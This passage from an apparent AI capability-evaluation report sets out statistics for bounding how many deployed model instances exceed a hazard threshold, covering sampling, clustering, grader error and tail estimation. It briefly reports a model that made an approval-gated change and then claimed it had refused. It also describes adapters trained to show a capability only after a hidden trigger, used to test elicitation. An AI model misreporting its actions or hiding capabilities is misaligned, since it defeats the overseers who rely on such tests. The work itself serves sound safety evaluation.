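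A topic classifier would flag memories about subjects such as microbiology or software vulnerabilities. It targets the content that matters, and a provider could run it automatically on every stored entry. It would probably flag many students and journalists whose memories contain no useful procedures, which wastes tests but does not invalidate the bound. Misses are more serious. A classifier that judges entries one at a time could overlook a project spread across many harmless-looking notes, and someone deliberately building a dangerous memory could avoid the obvious words. For tenant adapters, the classifier would have to examine the training data.

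Short proxy tests measure capability directly, but running them on every state takes many trials. A ten-problem test on all million states takes 10 million trials, over 30 times as many as full 100-problem tests on 3,000 states. Short tests are also noisy. Suppose the threshold is 60% correct, an unchanged instance solves 50% of the problems, and an instance above the threshold solves 62%. A screen that flags six or more correct answers out of ten would catch only 68% of the 62% instances and would flag 38% of the unchanged ones. Catching at least 90% would require lowering the pass mark to four, which would flag 83% of the unchanged instances.

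Proxy tests therefore make more sense after memory size or topic has reduced the number of candidates. But each additional step misses some exceeding instances. If a topic classifier catches 90% and a proxy test catches 90% of those that remain, the combined catch rate is 81%. Running the proxy test on a smaller model would take less compute, but in the banking experiment the same memory raised two models' scores by very different amounts, so a small model's gain might not predict a large one's well.

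Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of a screen. If 0.048% of states exceed, a screen that never flags anything is right 99.95% of the time but has a catch rate of zero. Choi and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when one language model judged another's answers. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but calibrating it as a judge would have taken four times as many human checks as estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy directly from a random sample. Of 56 pairs of models on that benchmark, only six needed fewer human checks with a judge than without one, and none did on a second benchmark, which included images. These figures are for estimating average accuracy, and a judge that is inefficient for that might still be useful for finding rare cases.

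### How to validate a screen

An assessor can measure a screen's catch rate only on instances known to exceed the capability threshold. If the screen flags all of 29 such instances, its catch rate is at least 90% at 95% confidence. If it misses one, the assessor needs 46 instances to support the same claim. If 0.048% of instances exceed the threshold, finding 29 of them by random sampling would take about 60,000 full tests.

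The two samples from the fleet cannot replace this evidence. Suppose 15 of the 1,500 sampled flagged states exceed, which suggests that about 100 of the 10,000 flagged states do. Even if all 1,500 sampled unflagged states are clean, up to 1,980 unflagged states could still exceed, so the catch rate could be as low as 5%. To establish a catch rate of 90%, the assessor would have to show that no more than 11 unflagged states exceed, which would take more than 200,000 clean tests.

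The practical alternative is to deliberately build instances that exceed the threshold. Testers could fill memories with relevant procedures or train adapters on technical material, confirm with the full test that the resulting instances exceed the threshold, and then run the screen on them. But these instances reflect the testers' own ideas about how an instance becomes dangerous. A topic classifier may catch all 29 memories that specialists wrote in plain English and miss a real one made of abbreviations in another language. To reduce this problem, a separate team that doesn't know how the screen works could build the instances and vary their language, length and style. The measured catch rate would still apply only to instances like those the team built.

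The final bound also has to include the uncertainty in the catch rate. If the assessor uses 95% confidence for both the catch rate and the fleet sample, the combined confidence could be as low as 90%. Using 97.5% for each restores 95% overall, but requires 36 planted instances with no misses instead of 29 and raises the bound from 0.0022% to 0.0027%. This change is small compared with the risk that the planted instances are unrepresentative, which no confidence level covers. The provider would also have to repeat the validation after changing the memory system, because the new version may store the same material in a form that the screen misses.

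An assessor can guard against a bad screen by testing enough unflagged states to pass the fleet without relying on the screen. About 2,965 clean unflagged tests keep the assumption-free bound at 0.1%, and another 1,500 clean flagged tests lower the bound to 0.0022% if the 90% catch rate holds. The total of about 4,465 tests is about 50% more than a simple random sample needs. If the screen turns out to have missed most exceeding instances, the assessor has to withdraw the lower bound, but the fleet still passes at 0.1%.

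## Shared enterprise adapters and clustered samples

An assessor could bound the share of the example fleet's 400,000 seats that exceed the threshold by testing 3,000 seats drawn at random. A seat counts as exceeding the threshold if the instance its employee uses does. The 3,000 seats would belong to about 1,550 tenants, and the assessor would need permission and a working connection at each one. Testing 20 seats at each of 150 tenants is far easier but can be much less informative, even though it also takes 3,000 tests.

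In the extreme case, a tenant's 200 seats all use the shared adapter and store nothing of their own, so they all give access to the same instance. Testing 20 seats tests that instance 20 times, which reduces the noise in its score but gives no information about the other 1,999 adapters. The assessor may as well test adapters instead of seats, and would need to test 1,263 adapters to meet the 0.1% tolerance, as calculated earlier.

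### How much a second seat adds

Let *x* be 1 if a seat exceeds and 0 otherwise. If *P* is the share of seats that exceed, *x* has variance *S*² = *P*(1 − *P*) across the fleet. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the correlation between the *x* values of two seats at the same tenant. It is 0 if seats at the same tenant are no more alike than seats at different tenants, and 1 if all seats at each tenant have the same result.

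When the assessor averages *m* seats at one tenant, the variance of the average contains *m* variances of *S*² and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of ρ*S*²:

[*mS*² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρ*S*²] / *m*² = (*S*²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Averaging over *t* independently drawn tenants divides this by *t*. A simple random sample of the same *mt* seats would have variance *S*²/(*mt*), so the ratio of the two variances is

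design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

According to Kalton, Brick and Lê's *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, the statistician Leslie Kish coined the term "design effect" in 1965. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the size of a simple random sample with the same precision.

With 20 seats per tenant and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so the 3,000 tests provide about as much information as 286 independent ones. If all are clean, the upper bound is about 1%. At ρ = 1, the effective sample size falls to 150 and the bound is 2%, twenty times the tolerated share. Testing more seats at the same tenants would hardly help. At ρ = 0.5, testing all 200 seats at each of the 150 tenants would take 30,000 tests and raise the effective sample size only from 286 to 299.

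### Values of ρ in other fields and in AI evaluation

Within-cluster correlations vary too much between populations for an assessor to borrow a value from another study. In *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, Aliaga and Ren (2006) found an average correlation (ρ) of 0.06 for selected indicators in 48 household surveys. *A Randomized Large-Scale Cross-Sectional Serological Survey of Hepatitis E Virus Infection* estimated a within-herd correlation of 0.6 for hepatitis E antibodies in Belgian pigs. With 20 units per cluster, the first value gives a design effect of about 2 and the second about 12. Kalton and colleagues warn against importing a design effect from another survey, partly for this reason.

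In AI evaluation, the clusters are usually groups of related test questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposed clustered standard errors, which add the products of deviations within each group to the ordinary variance. Miller, who works at Anthropic, compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three benchmarks using Anthropic models. In DROP and RACE-H, several questions concern the same passage of text, while MGSM has the same mathematics questions in ten languages. The last two columns below are calculated from Miller's ratios, assuming that all groups are equal in size.

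| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Design effect | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 0.5 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 0.3 |

DROP's 9,622 questions are therefore worth only about 1,030 independent ones.

The Python library *evalci* (2026) automates such corrections by resampling whole clusters instead of single answers to estimate the error. However, *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for clustered errors. With 11 to 20, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has an actual rate of 8% to 12%. A pilot at 15 tenants would have the same problem, regardless of how many seats it covered.

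Two other papers apply the intraclass correlation to AI agents. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates differences between tasks from differences between repeated trials of the same task, and *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) separates differences between agent configurations from run-to-run noise. None of these AI papers measures ρ between seats at one tenant or between users who share a memory file, so the 0.5 in the example is an assumption.

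### When no tested seat exceeds

Clustered standard errors are no use when every result in a sample is zero, because every deviation from the average is then zero, and so is the standard error. Resampling whole tenants doesn't help, because each new sample also consists entirely of zeros.

Survey statisticians often put the effective sample size into the exact Clopper–Pearson formula instead. The CDC, the US public health agency, considers this method reliable for shares near zero and generally conservative. But when there are no events, the sample provides no estimate of the design effect. In that case, the agency's standard, *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih, Malec et al., 2017), calls for using the full sample size and flagging the result for review. For 3,000 clean seats at 150 tenants, this would give a bound of about 0.1%,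 which could be far too low.

An assessor can take ρ from a pilot or assume a value, as in the calculation above. The resulting bound is still an approximation, because a design effect describes the variance of an estimate and not the probability of a clean sample. The *beta-binomial* model gives that probability directly. It lets the exceeding share vary from tenant to tenant according to a beta distribution with mean *P*. The IPPC gives the formula for pests that cluster in boxes of produce. In terms of ρ, the chance that all *m* seats at a tenant are clean is

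∏ [1 − *P*/(1 + *j*θ)], multiplied over *j* from 0 to *m* − 1, where θ = ρ/(1 − ρ)

The first seat thus counts as a full observation, the second as 1/(1 + θ) of one, the third as 1/(1 + 2θ), and so on. At ρ = 0.5, θ is 1, and the 20 seats count as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6 observations. The 150 tenants then provide about 540 observations, giving an upper bound of 0.55%.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Bound from design effect | Beta-binomial bound |
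|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 1,034 | 0.29% | 0.18% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 286 | 1.0% | 0.55% |
| 0.9 | 18.1 | 166 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 20 | 150 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The beta-binomial bound is lower in the middle rows because the beta distribution includes many tenants with only a few exceeding seats, which makes it easier to find at least one. Real tenants may not follow that pattern. *Evaluation using latent class models of the diagnostic performances*, a study of Q fever antibodies in livestock, uses a model in which some herds have no infection and the rest have varying shares of infected animals. Tenants could be similar, with half the seats exceeding at a few tenants and none at the others. ρ would again be about 0.5, and 20 tests at an affected tenant would almost certainly find an exceeding seat. The clean sample would then limit affected tenants to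 2% of the total and exceeding seats to 1%, compared with 0.55% under the beta-binomial model with the same ρ.

*Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) provides some support for the beta-binomial model. In its simulations of small, clustered benchmarks, only a Bayesian version of the model produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should. Clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow. But the simulated success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so the result is weak evidence about how the model performs for shares near 0.1%.

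The IPPC also notes that inspectors generally don't know the degree of clustering, so the model may be impractical for routine use. An assessor who doesn't know it either can count tenants rather than seats. Whatever the value of ρ, 150 clean tenants support a bound of 2%, because in the worst case every seat exceeds the threshold at a few tenants and none does elsewhere.

### Adapters combined with individual memories

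Often a shared adapter will sit under a separate memory for each employee. If the two effects simply add up, the variance in capability scores has a tenant part from the adapters, σ²_A, and a seat part from the memories, σ²_M. The intraclass correlation of the scores is then

ρ = σ²_A / (σ²_A + σ²_M)

A pilot with *m* seats at each tenant can separate the two parts. The average variance between seats at the same tenant, *MS*_within, estimates σ²_M. The variance between tenant averages, multiplied by *m*, is *MS*_between, and it has an expected value of σ²_M + *m*σ²_A. The adapters' variance is therefore

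σ²_A = (*MS*_between − *MS*_within) / *m*

If a pilot with five seats per tenant gives mean squares of 54 between tenants and 9 within them, σ²_A is (54 − 9)/5 = 9, and ρ is 0.5. Test noise counts as part of the seat variance unless the assessor repeats tests on the same seat. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* subtracts each task's average before pooling results from several tasks, because differences in difficulty would otherwise inflate ρ. A pilot that combines biology and hacking tests needs the same correction.

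The ρ for scores can differ greatly from the ρ for exceeding *T*. If scores follow a normal distribution with a ρ of 0.5 and 0.1% of seats exceed *T*, then when one seat exceeds it, another seat at the same tenant has only about a 5% chance of doing so. The ρ for exceeding *T* is then about 0.05, and the design effect for 20 seats is about 2 instead of 10.5. The ρ for exceeding *T* could instead be close to 1 if most adapters change little but a few, trained on hazardous material, lift every seat that uses them above *T*. A pilot would probably miss those few adapters, so its ρ should not be used to justify a low bound.

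The choice of *m* depends on both ρ and cost. Let *c*₁ be the cost of gaining access to a tenant and *c*₂ the cost of testing a seat. Testing *m* seats at each of *t* tenants costs *t*(*c*₁ + *mc*₂), and for a fixed budget the variance is smallest at

*m* = √[(*c*₁/*c*₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

Aliaga and Ren use this formula for household surveys. In their eight examples, visiting a new area costs between 10 and 52 times as much as one more interview. They recommend about 20 women per area when costs and correlations are moderate.

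If access to a tenant costs as much as 20 seat tests, testing 20 seats at each of 150 tenants costs as much as 6,000 seat tests. Twenty seats per tenant is almost exactly the best number when ρ = 0.05, but the best number falls to between four and five when ρ = 0.5. In that case, the assessor could test five seats at each of 240 tenants for the same money, which raises the effective sample size from 286 to 400 with fewer than half as many tests.

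An assessor who knows nothing about ρ and wants the lowest bound from a clean sample should test only one seat per tenant. The budget then covers 285 tenants, and the bound is about 1.05% instead of 2%. To get below 0.1%, the assessor could test two seats at every one of the 2,000 tenants. If all 4,000 tests are clean, the bound is about 0.075% whatever the value of ρ, because the sample includes every tenant that has only exceeding seats. But at these prices, this design costs more than seven times as much as the original.

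### Tenants of very different sizes

Every tenant in the example fleet has 200 seats, so the share of exceeding tenants equals the share of exceeding seats when only the adapter matters. Real customers range from small offices to multinational companies. Suppose 20 large tenants have 10,000 seats each and the other 1,980 have about 101 each, for the same total of 400,000. If two large tenants' adapters exceed, they make up 0.1% of tenants, which is within the tolerance, but 5% of seats. If three small tenants' adapters exceed, they make up 0.15% of tenants, which is above the tolerance, but less than 0.08% of seats.

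The share of tenants better measures how often a company's training produces an exceeding adapter, while the share of seats is more relevant to how many employees could misuse one. An assessor should therefore choose between them before drawing the sample.

The choice also affects the design. If the assessor draws 150 of these tenants with equal chances and tests 20 seats at each, only about 30 of the 3,000 tests will be at large tenants, which have half of all seats. To estimate the share of seats, the assessor has to give each of those 30 results about 99 times the weight of each other result. If large and small tenants have similar exceeding shares, the unequal weights alone raise the variance about 25-fold, according to Kish's formula, which Kalton and colleagues explain. Clustering raises the variance further. Drawing tenants with probability proportional to their size avoids most of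 the increase from weighting.

### Less visible clusters

Instances can also share material across tenants and users. A software vendor may give all its clients the same template of instructions and skills. Several companies may load the same public skill library, and thousands of users may import the same memory file posted online. A copied memory can have a large effect, as the exchange of memories in the banking experiment showed.

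Such copying does not invalidate a simple random sample. Even if 100,000 of the million personal memory states contain the same file, 2,995 clean states drawn at random still put an upper bound of 0.1% on the share that exceed the threshold. If the file pushed its users' instances over the threshold, at least 10% of the fleet would exceed it, and the sample would almost certainly include some of them. *GYROval* cites work by Abadie and colleagues for the point that whether an analyst must adjust for clusters depends on how the sample was drawn as well as on whether members of a cluster are alike.

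The danger arises when the assessor recruits instances through a source they share. For example, three vendors might each introduce 50 clients. If the vendor's template alone determines whether a client's instance exceeds, those 150 tenants count as only three observations, and the upper bound when none exceeds is 63%. Volunteers from a single online forum could pose a similar problem.

Shared files also make results go out of date suddenly. If 400 of the 2,000 tenants use one template and its vendor adds a skill that lifts them all above *T*, the share of tenants above *T* immediately rises to at least 20%.

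A provider could record which templates and skill libraries each tenant loads, and compare digital fingerprints of imported files to find identical copies without reading them. This check would miss edited copies. When a tested instance scores above *T*, the assessor can remove the shared file and test again. If the score falls below *T*, every other instance with that file needs checking. The assessor can also attach a widely used file to the base model and test it, though this would not show what the file does when combined with each tenant's own adapter and data.

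## Correcting for tests that make mistakes

The sample sizes so far assume that the test classifies every instance correctly. A real test misses some exceeding instances and flags some that do not exceed. *Sensitivity*, written Se, is the probability that the test flags an exceeding instance. The *false positive rate*, *f*, is the probability that it flags an instance that is not exceeding.

### What goes wrong inside one test

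A language model's output is partly random, so the same instance scores differently from run to run. With a threshold of 60% correct on a test of 100 problems, an instance with a true success rate of 62% reaches the threshold only about 70% of the time, while an unchanged instance with a rate of 50% reaches it by luck about 3% of the time. With 300 fresh problems, the first figure rises to 78% and the second drops to 0.03%. Longer tests therefore sharply reduce false alarms but still miss many instances just above the threshold.

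Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured this variation for harmful mistakes by AI agents in simulated business software. Nine models attempted 20 tasks, each 8 to 32 times, and a program compared the database before and after every run. No model caused damage on every run of any task. Among 13 pairs of model and task that sometimes produced damage, a single run caused none 80% of the time on average. In a second group of models the figure was 57.5%, but Khurdi considers that group's five pairs too few to confirm the first result. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task, and at that rate an auditor would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once. The study measured harmful mistakes rather than capabilities, but a capability that appears in only some runs would be just as easy to miss.

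The grader can also be wrong about what a run achieved. One model family in Khurdi's study made a change that required approval and then said it had refused. Anyone grading the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal, because only the database showed the change. More runs do not correct this mistake, because the grader makes it every time.

Under-elicitation occurs when an instance can do a task but the test fails to bring out that ability. For example, an adapted instance's memory may hold the right procedure, but the search never retrieves it because the test question uses different words from the user's. A tenant's adapter may also depend on tools that the test copy lacks. Under-elicitation lowers sensitivity without adding false alarms, and repeating the test does not correct it if every run uses the same prompts and tools.

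Sensitivity is the product of the success rates at each step. If the test brings out the capability in 90% of exceeding instances, 95% of those score at or above *T*, and the grader recognises 94% of those scores, sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.94, or about 0.8. Perfect grading and unlimited runs would raise it only to 0.9.

### From the flagged share to the true share

If a share *p* of the fleet exceeds, the test correctly flags Se·*p* of the fleet and wrongly flags *f*(1 − *p*). The apparent share, *a*, is the sum:

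*a* = Se·*p* + *f*(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = (*a* − *f*) / (Se − *f*)

The second formula is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening.

With *p* = 0.1%, Se = 0.8 and *f* = 1%, the test flags 0.08% of the fleet correctly and 0.999% wrongly, so about 93% of flagged instances are false alarms. In a sample of 3,000 personal memory states from the example fleet, the assessor should expect about 32 flags, 30 of them false. Without correction, the estimated exceeding share would be nearly eleven times the true share.

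Errors distort estimates of a common trait much less. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, scanned 31,132 downloadable skills for AI agents and flagged 26.1% as having a security vulnerability. Their scanner had a precision of 86.7% (the share of flags that are right) and a sensitivity of 82.5%. If the skills used to check the scanner were typical of the market, the true share would be 26.1% × 0.867 / 0.825, or 27.4%, because false positives and missed vulnerabilities nearly cancel. The same figures imply a false positive rate of about 4.8%. If only 0.1% of skills were vulnerable, fewer than 2% of the scanner's flags would be right.

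Sensitivity also changes what a clean sample can support. In the sample-size formula, Se·*p* takes the place of *p*:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − Se·*p*)

At a tolerated share of 0.1%, the assessor needs 2,995 clean results from a perfect test, 3,744 from a test with a sensitivity (Se) of 0.8, 5,990 if Se is 0.5, and 14,978 if Se is 0.2. But with a false positive rate of 1%, a sample of 3,744 would contain about 37 false alarms, so the assessor would almost never see a completely clean sample without retesting.

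### Uncertain error rates

An assessor has to estimate Se and *f* from instances whose true status is known. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the following variance for the corrected share, with *m*₁ known exceeding and *m*₀ known non-exceeding cases:

*V* = [*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *p*² Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁] / (Se − *f*)²

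In the worked example with 3,000 tests, the standard error is 0.24 percentage points, more than twice the share being estimated, even if the assessor knows both error rates exactly. Measuring *f* on 1,000 known non-exceeding instances instead raises the standard error to 0.46 points. Measuring Se on only 40 known exceeding instances adds almost nothing, because *p*² is tiny.

Small errors in *f* therefore matter most. Suppose the test flags 1.079% of the sample. If *f* is 0.8% rather than 1%, the corrected share is 0.35%, and if *f* is 1.2%, it is negative. With *f* at 1%, raising Se from 0.6 to 1 only lowers the corrected share from 0.13% to 0.08%.

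Minimising *V* in this example takes about 250 known non-exceeding instances for every known exceeding one. Lee and colleagues offer a simpler rule that uses the apparent share in place of the true one, which would give about 20 to 1. Their rule assumes an accurate judge, and it gives the wrong ratio here because most of the apparent share is false alarms. Either ratio suits an assessor who has few exceeding instances. The base model is one known non-exceeding case, but testing it repeatedly would not show how often a long, technical memory produces impressive wrong answers that fool the grader.

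For a clean sample, uncertainty about Se matters more. If the test detects 32 of 40 known exceeding instances, Se could be as low as 0.67 at 95% confidence, and the assessor needs about 4,470 clean tests instead of 3,744. Using 97.5% confidence for each of the two estimates, as with a screen's catch rate, raises the number to about 5,730.

The denominator, Se − *f*, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for one that flags exceeding and other instances equally often. When *J* falls from 0.79 to 0.2, the same sampling noise produces a standard error about four times as large. The correction is undefined when *J* is 0, because the flags carry no information.

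### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to correct an imperfect test does not need Se or *f* at all. In prediction-powered inference, the assessor gives the ordinary test to a large random sample and establishes the truth for a smaller one, for instance through weeks of expert work on each instance. The estimate is

*p* = *a* − average of (test result − truth) in the smaller sample

where each result is 1 or 0. A refinement called PPI++ gives the ordinary test less weight when it is a poor guide.

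*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance in large samples than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. The paper also compares the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. With human votes for a tenth of the comparisons, the Rogan–Gladen intervals for a model's win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, while the PPI++ intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. In simulations with *J* = 0.2, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals.

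This advantage depends on drawing the smaller sample at random from the same population. At an exceeding share of 0.1%, a random sample of 200 instances has an 82% chance of containing no exceeding instance, so it would usually give no information about misses. If an assessor adds deliberately built exceeding instances, the sample is no longer random and the method fails. If half of the smaller sample were built and the error rates were as before, prediction-powered inference would put the exceeding share at 10.6% instead of 0.1%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 0.1% because, as Lee and colleagues show, it needs the judge to make errors at the same rates in both samples but allows the proportion of positives to differ. For a fleet with rare exceeding instances, this is a strong reason to accept Rogan–Gladen's wider intervals.

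Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a pass-or-fail test. They convert the tolerated share of exceeding instances into a limit on the share of tests flagged, then lower that limit to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the judge. For the example fleet, a tolerated share of 0.1% corresponds to 1.079% flagged. With 3,000 tests and known error rates, the fleet passes if at most 23 states are flagged. False alarms alone average 30, so even a fleet with no exceeding instances would pass only about one time in nine. It would need about 46,000 tests to have an even chance of passing.

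Experts could also label a random sample directly, without a cheap judge. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge is worth using. For a fleet exactly at the 0.1% tolerance and a judge with Se = 0.8, the false positive rate must be below about 0.05%. Under Lee and colleagues' version of the condition, a judge that is right 99% of the time on both positives and negatives helps only if the true share of positives is between about 1% and 99%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

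All three papers deal mainly with much more common outcomes. Chen and colleagues simulated shares from 10% to 90%, the lowest non-zero share in Lee and colleagues' simulations was 5%, and Feng and colleagues' synthetic example uses a tolerance of 25%. Feng and colleagues warn that their normal approximation may lose accuracy when failures are rare, so the fleet figures above are rough. Even so, they show that arithmetic alone can't correct for a 1% false positive rate.

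### A judge that reported nothing

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared an automated judge with human reviewers on an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of conversations, the judge's pipeline caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people found, a sensitivity of about 0.2. In a larger batch of 100 conversations, it flagged nothing, while people confirmed 23 defects. With *a* = 0, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero or negative whatever the error rates, so the correction could not recover any of the 23.

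Finding no defects can still support an upper bound on the defect rate if somebody has shown that the test catches a known fraction of defective cases. With a reliable sensitivity of 0.2 per conversation, 100 clean conversations would put the upper bound at 15%. The coffee study doesn't establish such a sensitivity. Its 0.2 is a rate per recurring pattern, not per conversation, and in the larger batch the judge caught none of 23, so its sensitivity could be zero.

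The judge had detected many of the problems. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate that decided whether a conversation passed did not use its notes or quality scores. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent broke down or violated a fixed rule. An assessor who had checked only the judge's notes would have greatly overestimated the whole system's sensitivity. Running known exceeding instances through every step, up to the recorded verdict, would expose a fault like this.

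### Measuring sensitivity when exceeding instances are scarce

Random sampling would find too few instances that exceed the capability threshold to measure the full test's sensitivity (Se), so testers will probably have to build them, as they would to validate a quick screening test. But here they can't use the full test to confirm that the built instances have the capability, because they would discard the ones in which the test fails to bring it out.

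The confirmation therefore has to come from a stronger method, such as giving specialists who know what the memory contains weeks to get the instance to use it. Testers without that knowledge would then run the ordinary test on every confirmed instance. Testers could also train adapters that show a capability only after a particular phrase, then check whether colleagues who don't know the phrase can elicit it. This would test elicitation severely, though few real tenants would hide a capability this well.

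An assessor needs the average sensitivity over the real instances in the fleet that exceed *T*. Built instances with clean notes and strong skills will usually be easier to detect than real ones just above *T*. It would be safer to build many that barely exceed *T* and report sensitivity for them separately.

Error rates may also not carry over from one domain to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models grade two smaller models' answers to exam questions. One judge's *J* for Gemma 3's answers was about 0.40 in mathematics but 0.09 in biology. The same judge's *J* for Qwen 2.5's biology answers was 0.38. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 in biology, but Rogan–Gladen with one calibration for both models estimated that it was 33 points less accurate, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++, calibrated separately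 for each model, correctly showed Gemma 3 ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points.

Fiedler's judge did badly on Gemma 3 in biology mainly because it accepted wrong answers, so the result is stronger evidence about false positives than about sensitivity. Chen and colleagues report sensitivity separately for GPT-5.2 as a judge, at 0.82 on one pair of models and 0.64 on another. Each estimate comes from fewer than 50 human votes, so chance could account for much of the gap. Neither study compares tenants, but an assessor should still measure Se separately for, say, life-science and software tenants, or apply the lowest value found to every tenant.

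Low sensitivity is especially damaging among the 2,000 tenants, because the assessor can't add more of them. With Se = 0.8, ruling out three or more exceeding tenants takes about 1,580 clean tests instead of 1,263. If Se is below 0.63, even one clean test of every tenant is not enough, because if there were three exceeding tenants, the tests would miss all of them more than 5% of the time.

### Retesting and dividing the budget

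Retesting flagged instances removes most false alarms and adds little testing, because only about 1% of the sample needs it. It also lowers sensitivity, because an exceeding instance must now be caught in every test. The table assumes that errors in successive tests are independent. The thorough retest in the last row has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Rule for counting an instance | Sensitivity | False positive rate | False alarms among those counted, if 0.1% exceed | Clean results needed for a 0.1% bound |
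|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged once | 0.80 | 1% | 93% | 3,744 |
| Flagged twice | 0.64 | 0.01% | 14% | 4,680 |
| Flagged three times | 0.51 | 0.0001% | 0.2% | 5,850 |
| Flagged, then confirmed by a thorough retest | 0.76 | 0.001% | 1.3% | 3,941 |

The thorough retest is the best choice here. It adds only about 200 instances to the sample and about 40 retests, and a fleet with no exceeding instances would come out clean about 96% of the time. It is reasonable to assume that chance errors are independent between tests, but a grader that misjudges a certain style of answer will do so every time, so the retest should use new problems and a different grader. The assessor also has to fix the number of retests in advance, because when Se is 0.8, repeatedly retesting an exceeding instance has a 67% chance of producing a clean result within five attempts.

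Running every instance several times is a different use of the budget. It can raise sensitivity, but it leaves money for fewer instances. If opening an instance costs *c*₁, each run costs *c*₂ and *m* runs give a sensitivity of Se(*m*), the cheapest clean sample has the *m* that minimises

(*c*₁ + *m c*₂) / Se(*m*)

Suppose a capability appears in 16% of runs, about the rate at which Opus 4.6 caused damage in Khurdi's study, and an instance is flagged if any run succeeds. If opening an instance takes almost no effort, one run per instance is best. Establishing the 0.1% bound then takes about 18,700 runs, each on a different instance, compared with about 36,300 runs at ten per instance. If opening an instance takes as much effort as 20 runs, ten or eleven runs per instance is best, and ten takes over 70% less total effort than one.

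Personal memory states that a provider can attach automatically to a test copy are close to the first case. Tenants that require negotiation and a secure connection are closer to the second, and with only 2,000 of them the assessor has less choice. Even if the assessor tested every tenant, ruling out three exceeding adapters would take at least six runs on each, because the capability is so intermittent. With a false positive rate of 1% per run, six runs would also flag about 6% of harmless tenants, so nearly 120 would need retesting.

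## Estimating the most heavily adapted instances

A clean sample puts an upper bound on how many personal memory states exceed the capability threshold *T*, but not on how far they exceed it. Because the bound is based only on a count of scores above *T*, it is the same whether the highest sampled score was one point below *T* or 40 points below, although the fleet is much more likely to contain some very capable instances in the first case.

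Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that uses the highest observations in a sample to estimate how often even higher ones occur. Hydrologists use it to estimate rainfall heavier than any on record. An assessor could use it to estimate how many untested instances exceed *T*, and how capable the best of them is, even if no tested instance has reached *T*.

### Fitting a curve to the highest scores

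In peaks-over-threshold estimation, the assessor chooses a cut-off *u* below *T* and keeps only the instances that score above it. (Statisticians call *u* the threshold, but here that word is reserved for *T*.) If *Y* is an instance's score, the amounts by which scores exceed *u* approximately follow a *generalized Pareto distribution*:

P(*Y* − *u* > *x* | *Y* > *u*) ≈ (1 + ξ*x*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ, measured in points, determines how quickly the number of instances falls just above the cut-off. The shape ξ determines the tail's form at higher scores. If ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−*x*/σ), and each additional σ points divides the number of remaining instances by about 2.7. If ξ is positive, the tail eventually behaves like a power law. If ξ is negative, no instance can score above *u* + σ/|ξ|. Evaluators cannot infer ξ from the heavy tail in usage records, because capability need not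 grow in proportion to use.

A limit theorem from the 1970s justifies the formula. Under mild conditions, the excesses approach a generalized Pareto distribution as *u* rises towards the highest possible score, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) cites Balkema and de Haan (1974) for this theorem, and *L-moments for automatic threshold selection in extreme value analysis* (2019) cites Pickands (1975). The theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular cut-off is high enough. For normally distributed data, ξ is 0 in the limit, but *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) notes that convergence is so slow that practical fits give a negative ξ.

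Suppose an assessor tests 2,000 randomly drawn personal memory states. The top 100 score above *u* = 40, the fitted σ is 5, and the capability threshold is 80. The estimated exceeding share is

*P* = (100/2,000) × (1 + 40ξ/5)^(−1/ξ)

| Shape ξ | Estimated exceeding share | Exceeding states in the fleet | Score that one state in 2,000 exceeds | Score that one state in a million exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
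| −0.1 | 5 in a billion | 0.005 | 58 | 73 |
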